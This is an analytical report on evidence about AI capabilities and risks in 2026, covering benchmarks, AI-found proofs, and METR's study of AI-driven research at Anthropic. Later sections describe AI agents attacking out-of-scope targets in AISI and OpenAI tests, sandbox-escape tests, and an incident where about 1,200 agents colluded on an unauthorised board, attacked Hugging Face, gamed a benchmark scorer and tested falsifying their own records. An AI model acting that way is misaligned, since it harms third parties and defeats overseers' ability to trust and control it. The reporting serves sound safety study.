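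This is the best controlled evidence so far that an AI system can reason about unfamiliar problems. It is weaker than it would have been in March, because developers have since had six months to train models on similar games. ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for these scores, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, but the models may have practised on games of the same type. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. Even so, ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability.

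### METR's time horizon

METR's measure asks how long a task can be before an AI agent usually fails at it. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. A simple version of the curve is

p = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks in human time, and the agent itself may finish much faster.

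An agent with a long horizon can still be unreliable on shorter tasks. If b is 1 and H is 12 hours, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person 3 hours or less, and at least 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 7 minutes or less. An employer who needs very few errors may therefore find little use for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

METR's January 2026 table gave a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, the most recent value that METR's tasks can measure with reasonable confidence. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours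 were unreliable with its current tasks.

This limit exists because METR's task set contains few long tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the agent often fails. If only ten tasks were longer than 16 hours, one additional success would raise the agent's success rate on those tasks by ten percentage points, and a scoring error on a single task could change the estimated horizon by many hours. New tasks are also expensive. Timing three skilled people on a task that takes four working weeks requires 12 weeks of paid work, and the task is useful only while agents keep failing at it.

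In the January table, horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would reach 48 hours by October, but nobody has measured this. The trend is also based mostly on software tasks with clear success criteria. An agent with a 48-hour horizon on those tasks might do much worse at running a small office for two days, where colleagues change their minds and no program can score the result.

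### The Epoch Capabilities Index and uneven ability

One way to keep measuring after models outgrow a test is to combine many tests of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is a number that describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still have a place on the same scale if other models link the benchmarks they did take.

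Epoch estimates that the best model's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. These four models would be expected to score 8%, 31%, 50% and 85% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1. The scale's starting point is arbitrary, so 167 does not mean that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. The index is more useful for comparing rates of progress. The best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before, with no sign of a further speed-up in 2026.

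A single score can make two very different models look alike. Suppose one model scores 70% on each of four equally difficult benchmarks, and another scores 98%, 95%, 82% and 5%. Both average 70% and would have about the same index, but the second could be excellent at mathematics and nearly useless for some ordinary job. The index also leaves out any ability that has no benchmark, and benchmarks are easiest to make where a computer can mark the answers.

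The AI researcher Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the abilities of AI systems are still badly uneven. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his reply to Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while fully autonomous driving still doesn't exist despite billions of hours of training data. One reader answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of experience of the world. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't remove the unevenness. Many definitions of AGI ignore physical skill, so LeCun's example is stronger evidence that AI lacks general learning ability than that it falls short of AGI under those definitions.

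Newer models seem to be uneven too. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra, in use by late November, more intelligent but less useful in many respects, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. Early users he quotes praised Google's Gemini Neon for solving hard problems and analysing experiments, though one of them, Kelsey Piper, still thought Astra was much the best at writing fiction. These impressions come from users with different needs and add little to the test scores, but they suggest that the most intelligent model may not be the most useful.

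### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann Hypothesis

If an AI system proves a result nobody had proved before, it cannot have found the complete proof in its training data. Unproved mathematical results are therefore a test that developers cannot easily prepare for, and AI systems had remarkable success with them in autumn 2026.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal system that it can.

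International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent. These agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

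Mathematicians interviewed in September for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn anything from its 166 pages. On 20 November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, which carried a report by the news agency AFP, still described the proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted. The same day, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the problem.

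Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, released the same day, has been checked more thoroughly, even though it is much longer, at 17 million lines of Lean code. The main danger is that such a proof might prove the wrong theorem, because a small difference in how the code states a famous problem could make it easy. Volunteers therefore took the statement from Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean that experts had already reviewed. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result.

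The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Claude-Alpöge proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 21 November in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certification covers the original hypothesis, and Alpöge says his method also proves a broader version. Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, reports that a physics student's claimed refutation of the proof has not persuaded experts.

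The Clay Institute has not awarded its prize for either result. It requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money for Navier–Stokes. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute had not decided by early December whether Alpöge could receive the Riemann prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

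Nobody fully understands the Riemann proof yet, including Alpöge. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, so passing a computer check isn't enough. This objection matters a great deal for mathematics as a human activity, but it matters less as evidence about AI. An argument can be correct without being easy to read, and finding a correct argument this difficult takes ability whether or not anyone learns from it. Better explanations may also come quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has already used Claude to shorten the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

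### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Marcus doubts that these results reveal much about general ability. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that Claude could not have found it alone. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. Claude and Alpöge also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing similar, and answers outside mathematics are usually hard to verify so precisely. Marcus compares the result to 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, which led to little beyond chess.

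Alpöge's account supports part of this. He says he chose the approach by analogy with a simpler problem in which a similar argument works, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and supplied ideas that astonished him. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes this account at length. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, from The Washington Post, describing the pair as "A very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Because Alpöge guided the work, Claude was not working as an independent mathematician, but its contribution was not necessarily mechanical.

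The point about guidance applies less to Navier–Stokes, since OpenAI says its agents produced the proof. But people still helped by judging which problem was ready to be solved. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem, and mathematicians widely expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved.

One weakness of the comparison with Deep Blue is that Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a language model that also writes software and answers questions about medicine. Researchers could try Claude on other problems without building a new machine. It remains uncertain whether the training that made it so good at proofs also makes it better at work that a computer cannot check.

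Yudkowsky thinks the methods will carry over to anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. He and Marcus agree that AI does best where there is a reliable test, but disagree about how much important work has one. Software often has a reliable test, while a negotiation, a new law or a medical treatment whose effects take ten years to appear usually doesn't. AI research is in between, because researchers can measure whether a new model scores better, but the score may not capture what they want.

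Wang argues from recent history that AI ability spreads from one area to others. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. Raj reports Wang's view that such models already had enough raw intelligence for most jobs and lacked mainly specialist knowledge, context and practical skill. Over the next two years developers supplied much of what was missing, and AI became far better at coding, cybersecurity and long tasks. This is some evidence that mathematical ability appears early and other abilities follow, but it does not show that the first caused the others, because developers also trained models directly on code and on using software tools.

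Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the proof might be a sign that superintelligence is close, or that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

AI companies could test this directly by taking two copies of a model, training only one of them further on mathematics that Lean can check, and giving both a set of business, medical and scientific problems. Experts would then compare the answers without knowing which model had produced them. If the mathematical training helped, Marcus's objection would be much weaker. In October, after OpenAI released hundreds of further mathematical results, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that it had not disclosed its procedure or how often the system failed. Without this information, he wrote, the system might be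 a real step toward AGI or might have no generality at all. He is right that a list of successes cannot settle the matter, because it leaves out the system's failures.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

Better reasoning could make an AI agent safer by helping it understand instructions, or more dangerous by helping it get around obstacles in ways its users never considered. Two tests of GPT-6 Astra provide evidence for opposite conclusions.

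The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave agents a cybersecurity task in a simulation, with a set of permitted targets. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the permitted set by first compromising software that those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported AISI's results, which appeared at the end of September.

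OpenAI designed its own test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers, and Astra, which OpenAI calls its most aligned model, did so in none.

The tests count different things. AISI counts only completed attacks, so its figure depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Suppose a weaker model tries an attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 15% of those attempts, so that it completes an attack in 6% of runs. A stronger model that tries in only 30% of runs but almost always succeeds would complete an attack in nearly 30%. These numbers are invented, but they come close to AISI's results and show how a model could behave better, by trying less often,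 and still be more dangerous.

They cannot explain the whole difference, since a model that never went beyond its scope would complete no such attacks. The situations must also have mattered. Perhaps AISI's simulation offered an easier or more tempting route, or perhaps Astra had learned to behave well only in situations like OpenAI's test. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result. AISI is more independent, but it tested the model with the filters switched off, which most customers cannot do. That is a sensible way to study the model, but it doesn't show how often customers would see such an attack.

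Such results would be easier to interpret if tests separated willingness from ability. Mowshowitz describes Siren, a test released by Anthropic that places agents in 26 sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. It uses various temptations to find out whether agents can escape, whether they will try, and what makes an escape more likely. When ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, it saw no sign that the model tried to leave the sandbox where it ran its code. But this is weak evidence about how the model would behave when stuck, because an agent that can win the game it was given has little reason to escape.

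### Persuasion and biology

A system could also be dangerous because of what it helps people do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers at AISI and Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are more convincing evidence than survey answers would be, because people often say they agree with an argument and then don't act on it.

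But people in an experiment have agreed to take part in a conversation, whereas a voter can close the window or ask a friend, and will usually hear from the other side as well. The comparison also gives little evidence about whether reasoning was the cause. In an earlier study of about 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training for persuasion and the choice of instructions affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer could therefore make a fairly weak model persuasive. The number of conversations may matter more for social order than the skill in each one, since a single organisation could hold millions at once.

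Tests of biological risk have produced a less alarming result. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

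The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Good instructions don't give someone steady hands or the experience to notice that a sample has gone wrong. The trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. The group with AI would have needed about 14 completions, nearly three times as many as the other group, for the difference to be statistically significant. That group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly. Combining the tasks gave an estimate that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

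The models are also more than a year old. A stronger model might give better advice when an experiment fails, and a trained biologist might get more from it than a novice would. Only new trials could settle this, but developers have usually released better models by the time a trial is published.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Stronger reasoning may also help people make AI safer. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that AI systems working as researchers had reduced alignment failures, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. This is evidence against the view that more capable AI can only be more dangerous. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as the rest of AI research, safety might keep pace with capabilities.

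Alignment is easiest to improve where researchers can measure the failure. An AI system doing alignment research can try many training methods and keep the one with the lowest failure rate, and AI already excels at this kind of checkable work. But a model with a lower measured failure rate may have learned to behave well in general, or only in the situations the measure covers. Finding out which requires tests that neither the model nor the AI system doing the research has seen. This matters most for a model that deliberately hides bad behaviour, because it would do well on any test it recognised.

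If an AI system doing research had the wrong goals, it could also suggest methods that worked on today's models but left a weakness in later ones. People can check a single method carefully, but this becomes harder if AI systems propose thousands a week.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Any test of behaviour can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Files that are too tidy, or an obvious temptation that a real company would have removed, may reveal that a company is simulated. A model that notices may behave better than usual because it expects someone to examine the result, or worse because it concludes that nothing is real and an attack will do no harm. AISI's 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how Astra would act in a real network.

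Rare failures are hard to detect. If an agent behaves well in all of 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At a million tasks a day, that would mean 10,000 failures daily. Testers can look for rare failures by choosing difficult situations, but then the rate they measure no longer describes ordinary use.

Testing agents one at a time can also miss what happens when many work together. About 1,200 agents took part in the evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. An agent that would give up when working alone might continue if another agent sent it a stolen password. To study this, researchers would need to test whole groups of agents for as long as companies expect to run them, which may be days or weeks.

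## Measurements of AI-driven research inside AI companies

The argument for a sudden takeoff depends on whether AI is already helping companies build better AI, which tests of finished models cannot show. If it is, progress that has been gradual for years could become much faster inside a company before anyone outside noticed.

Until recently, almost all the evidence came from the companies' own accounts. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, examine its internal data. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

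### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, and figures on training compute, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

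METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR still depended on Anthropic for its evidence. According to extracts quoted by Mowshowitz, two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on METR's work. They probably understood the data better than anyone else, but METR would have had trouble noticing anything they left out.

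METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and the industry relies on growth in computing power. Their surprise makes the finding a little more credible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much faster the scores are rising

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

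Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, from Scripps News, reports that some disagreement remained within the team.

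The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. A ratio like this is sensitive to the earlier rate of progress. For example, if Anthropic's models gained 19 points in the past year, that would be 1.9 times an earlier rate of 10 points a year, but only 1.4 times a more typical rate of 13.5. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an exaggeration. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores could be the misleading ones.

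Unreleased models account for part of the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says METR examined three, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Those models are the best guide to what is happening now, but nobody outside the company can test them.

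### Whether AI caused the speed-up

A company can also get better models by spending more on training, and Mythos Preview may be an example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, suggested that the model belonged to a new tier of larger models, so the faster progress might last only until training compute returned to its usual trend.

METR had access to the training figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic could have kept using more training compute each year, as it had before. More staff, better data or more computing power for experiments could still have contributed to the acceleration.

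METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

The attribution to AI is less well supported than the measurement of pace. Nobody can observe Anthropic in October 2026 without its AI systems, so METR had to rely on interviews, surveys and ruling out other explanations. Anthropic could get better evidence by asking randomly chosen teams to use an older model for a month and comparing their progress with that of other teams, though a month might be too short for differences in research to appear.

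AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. As METR understands it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

METR also found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This matters because a shortage of chips for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect an acceleration to fade. However, METR is not confident in its assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

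### Redacted evidence and easily checked tasks

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

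Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

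Disclosure could help competitors, but a company could use that argument to hide almost anything important about its research. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in how people saw its progress. It is unclear whether that interest favored overstating or understating progress, because rapid progress might attract investors and alarm regulators. Anthropic could let a second group of independent experts check the full report without publishing the methods. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the information.

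Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

Another limitation is that AECI concentrates on work whose results are easy to verify, so METR warns that its estimate of the acceleration may be too high. METR says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have increased again recently and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

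### What employees say about their productivity

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than the benchmarks suggest. Those using the best internal model in October said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up each employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even a true twelvefold gain for employees could be consistent with METR's estimate, because in the feedback model described earlier, with its example numbers for the importance of experiments, 12 times as much thinking would make progress only about 2.4 times as fast.

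People may also confuse speed with value. Someone who can make charts ten times as fast will probably make some that nobody needs. In a May survey of AI's effect on work, METR (2026) found that participants' median estimate of their speedup was 3 times, while the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

An earlier claim of fourfold productivity at Anthropic drew a similar objection. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a more precise definition, under which AI gives a fourfold gain if the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance and have its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. According to the essay, a gain that large is very unlikely. A poll using this definition would still rely on opinion, but everyone would be answering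 the same question.

Counts of computer code are more objective but can overstate gains in productivity. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company said its figure almost certainly overstated the gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. He calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

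The estimated gain in research output depends heavily on the assumption that AI writes code as concisely as people do. If output rises with the cube root of the amount of useful code, eight times as much useful code doubles output. But if AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as many lines provide only four times as much useful code, and output rises to about 1.6 times its original level.

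### The August risk report

Anthropic's August risk report covered February to July 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace. It rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic expressed less confidence in this rating than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

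METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

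METR published its objections in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment. The two organisations agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but they disagree on two points.

- *The description of the pace.* Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR thinks "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall.
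- *The warning threshold.* METR thinks Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had not concluded that they had.

The difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in either organisation's estimates. Anthropic's public statement could therefore be accurate but misleading, because "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.97. METR's estimates do not prove the statement false, because Anthropic was describing the effect of AI, while METR's 1.9 covers every cause of faster progress, and its 80% share for AI would put AI's part below two.

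The disagreement about the threshold matters more in practice, because companies use such thresholds to decide when to take extra precautions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stood under the policy.

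METR had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report. In its original review, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the research itself. By August Anthropic was openly discussing that possibility, though METR still thought the company had understated how much AI had accelerated research.

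### Research that Claude "leads"

In September Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

This is compatible with METR's statement that AI could not yet make the most important contributions on its own, because Claude could lead many routine projects, such as cleaning data or repairing test software, while people still direct the few that matter most. The index also counts work that people supervise, which METR would not call fully autonomous.

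The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor measure of speed by itself. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the pace, people would also have to do the remaining work about one and a half times as fast. METR's finding that AI mainly assists people fits this well.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. A model might misjudge how much direction a person gave, especially if the important instruction came in an unrecorded meeting. Human experts could rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's answers. If they put Claude's share at 15% in both February and August, the reported rise would mostly be an error. A model bias of the same few points in both months would matter much less.

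Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that this research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so growth in the share of work Claude leads could slow well before it reaches 100%. But better models could make the harder tasks easier, and six months of data is too little to tell which effect will be stronger.

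### Naam's doubts and two rejected papers

The technology writer Ramez Naam looked for signs of acceleration in public data and took a sceptical view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat, although its models' benchmark scores had kept rising. If he is right, faster growth in benchmark scores may not mean that AI is getting much better at research.

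Naam also questioned the size of the jump at Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures mentions his attempt to convert Anthropic's score for the model to the public scale, using Claude Opus as the point of comparison. The conversion is a useful check because Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the score. On Epoch's own index, growth in the best score from any company has not sped up further in 2026, which supports his caution.

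Naam wrote before METR published its assessment, and he could not see the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate. Flat results on long tasks can also hide progress. Suppose an AI system must get all 20 steps of a research task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 70% to 80%, its chance of finishing the task rises only from about 0.1% to 1%, which looks flat. A further rise to 95% per step would take that chance to 36%. This is only a possible explanation, because results would also be flat if the models had stopped improving at research.

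Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

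Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not find the answers online. The study suggests that writing code and running experiments are easier for AI than producing research that experts accept. But it covered only two cases, and agents that produced acceptable research 30% of the time would still fail in both about half the time. The original authors may also have favoured their own approach to the question.

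AI could still have greatly accelerated research at Anthropic despite these failures. An agent that can do all the engineering would save a researcher a lot of time, even if the researcher had to choose the experiments and correct the conclusions. The study is stronger evidence against the idea that people had become unnecessary by July.

### One doubling or a pace that keeps rising

A company could double its pace once and then continue at the new speed, so METR's finding does not necessarily mean that recursive self-improvement will soon run by itself. Some people take the finding as a sign that it will, and Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts that less than a year away. The table shows progress in years at the old pace, and in every column the company makes two years of progress in the first year.

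| Time since the pace doubled | Pace returns to normal after one year | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 years | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 years | 5 | 8 | 30 |

Even a single doubling of the pace would leave governments and safety researchers half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. But the pace would then be steady, so they could plan around it. If the pace doubled every year, the fourth year would bring more progress than the first three combined, and a plan based on the previous year's pace would always be far too slow.

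METR's data mostly cover the first row of the table, where the three cases are identical. To distinguish them, METR would have to measure the pace again over the following year. This would be difficult because the estimate is uncertain. If the true pace rose from 1.9 times the old rate to 2.5, for instance, it would still be within METR's present confidence interval. Frequent measurements with the same benchmarks would help, as would a record of how much staff and computing power the company added.

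## Incidents and competitive decisions in 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which is evidence of how dangerous AI already is outside controlled tests. Companies and governments then had to decide how cautious to be while competing with one another, and their decisions are evidence of whether competition makes people careless.

### The attack on Hugging Face

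In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox and meant to keep all of them off the internet. On 8 July one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and started a message board on OpenAI's internal systems. More than 50 others posted there within hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

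*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) looked for the agents' purpose in the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and infrastructure that the group could share. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

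Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the benchmark, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look honest. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) describes agents that ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents tested ways to falsify the record of what they had done. However, the investigators rarely found agents that seemed to be trying to deceive people, and at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

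Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI conducted an internal investigation, then asked Hugging Face to cancel the login credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

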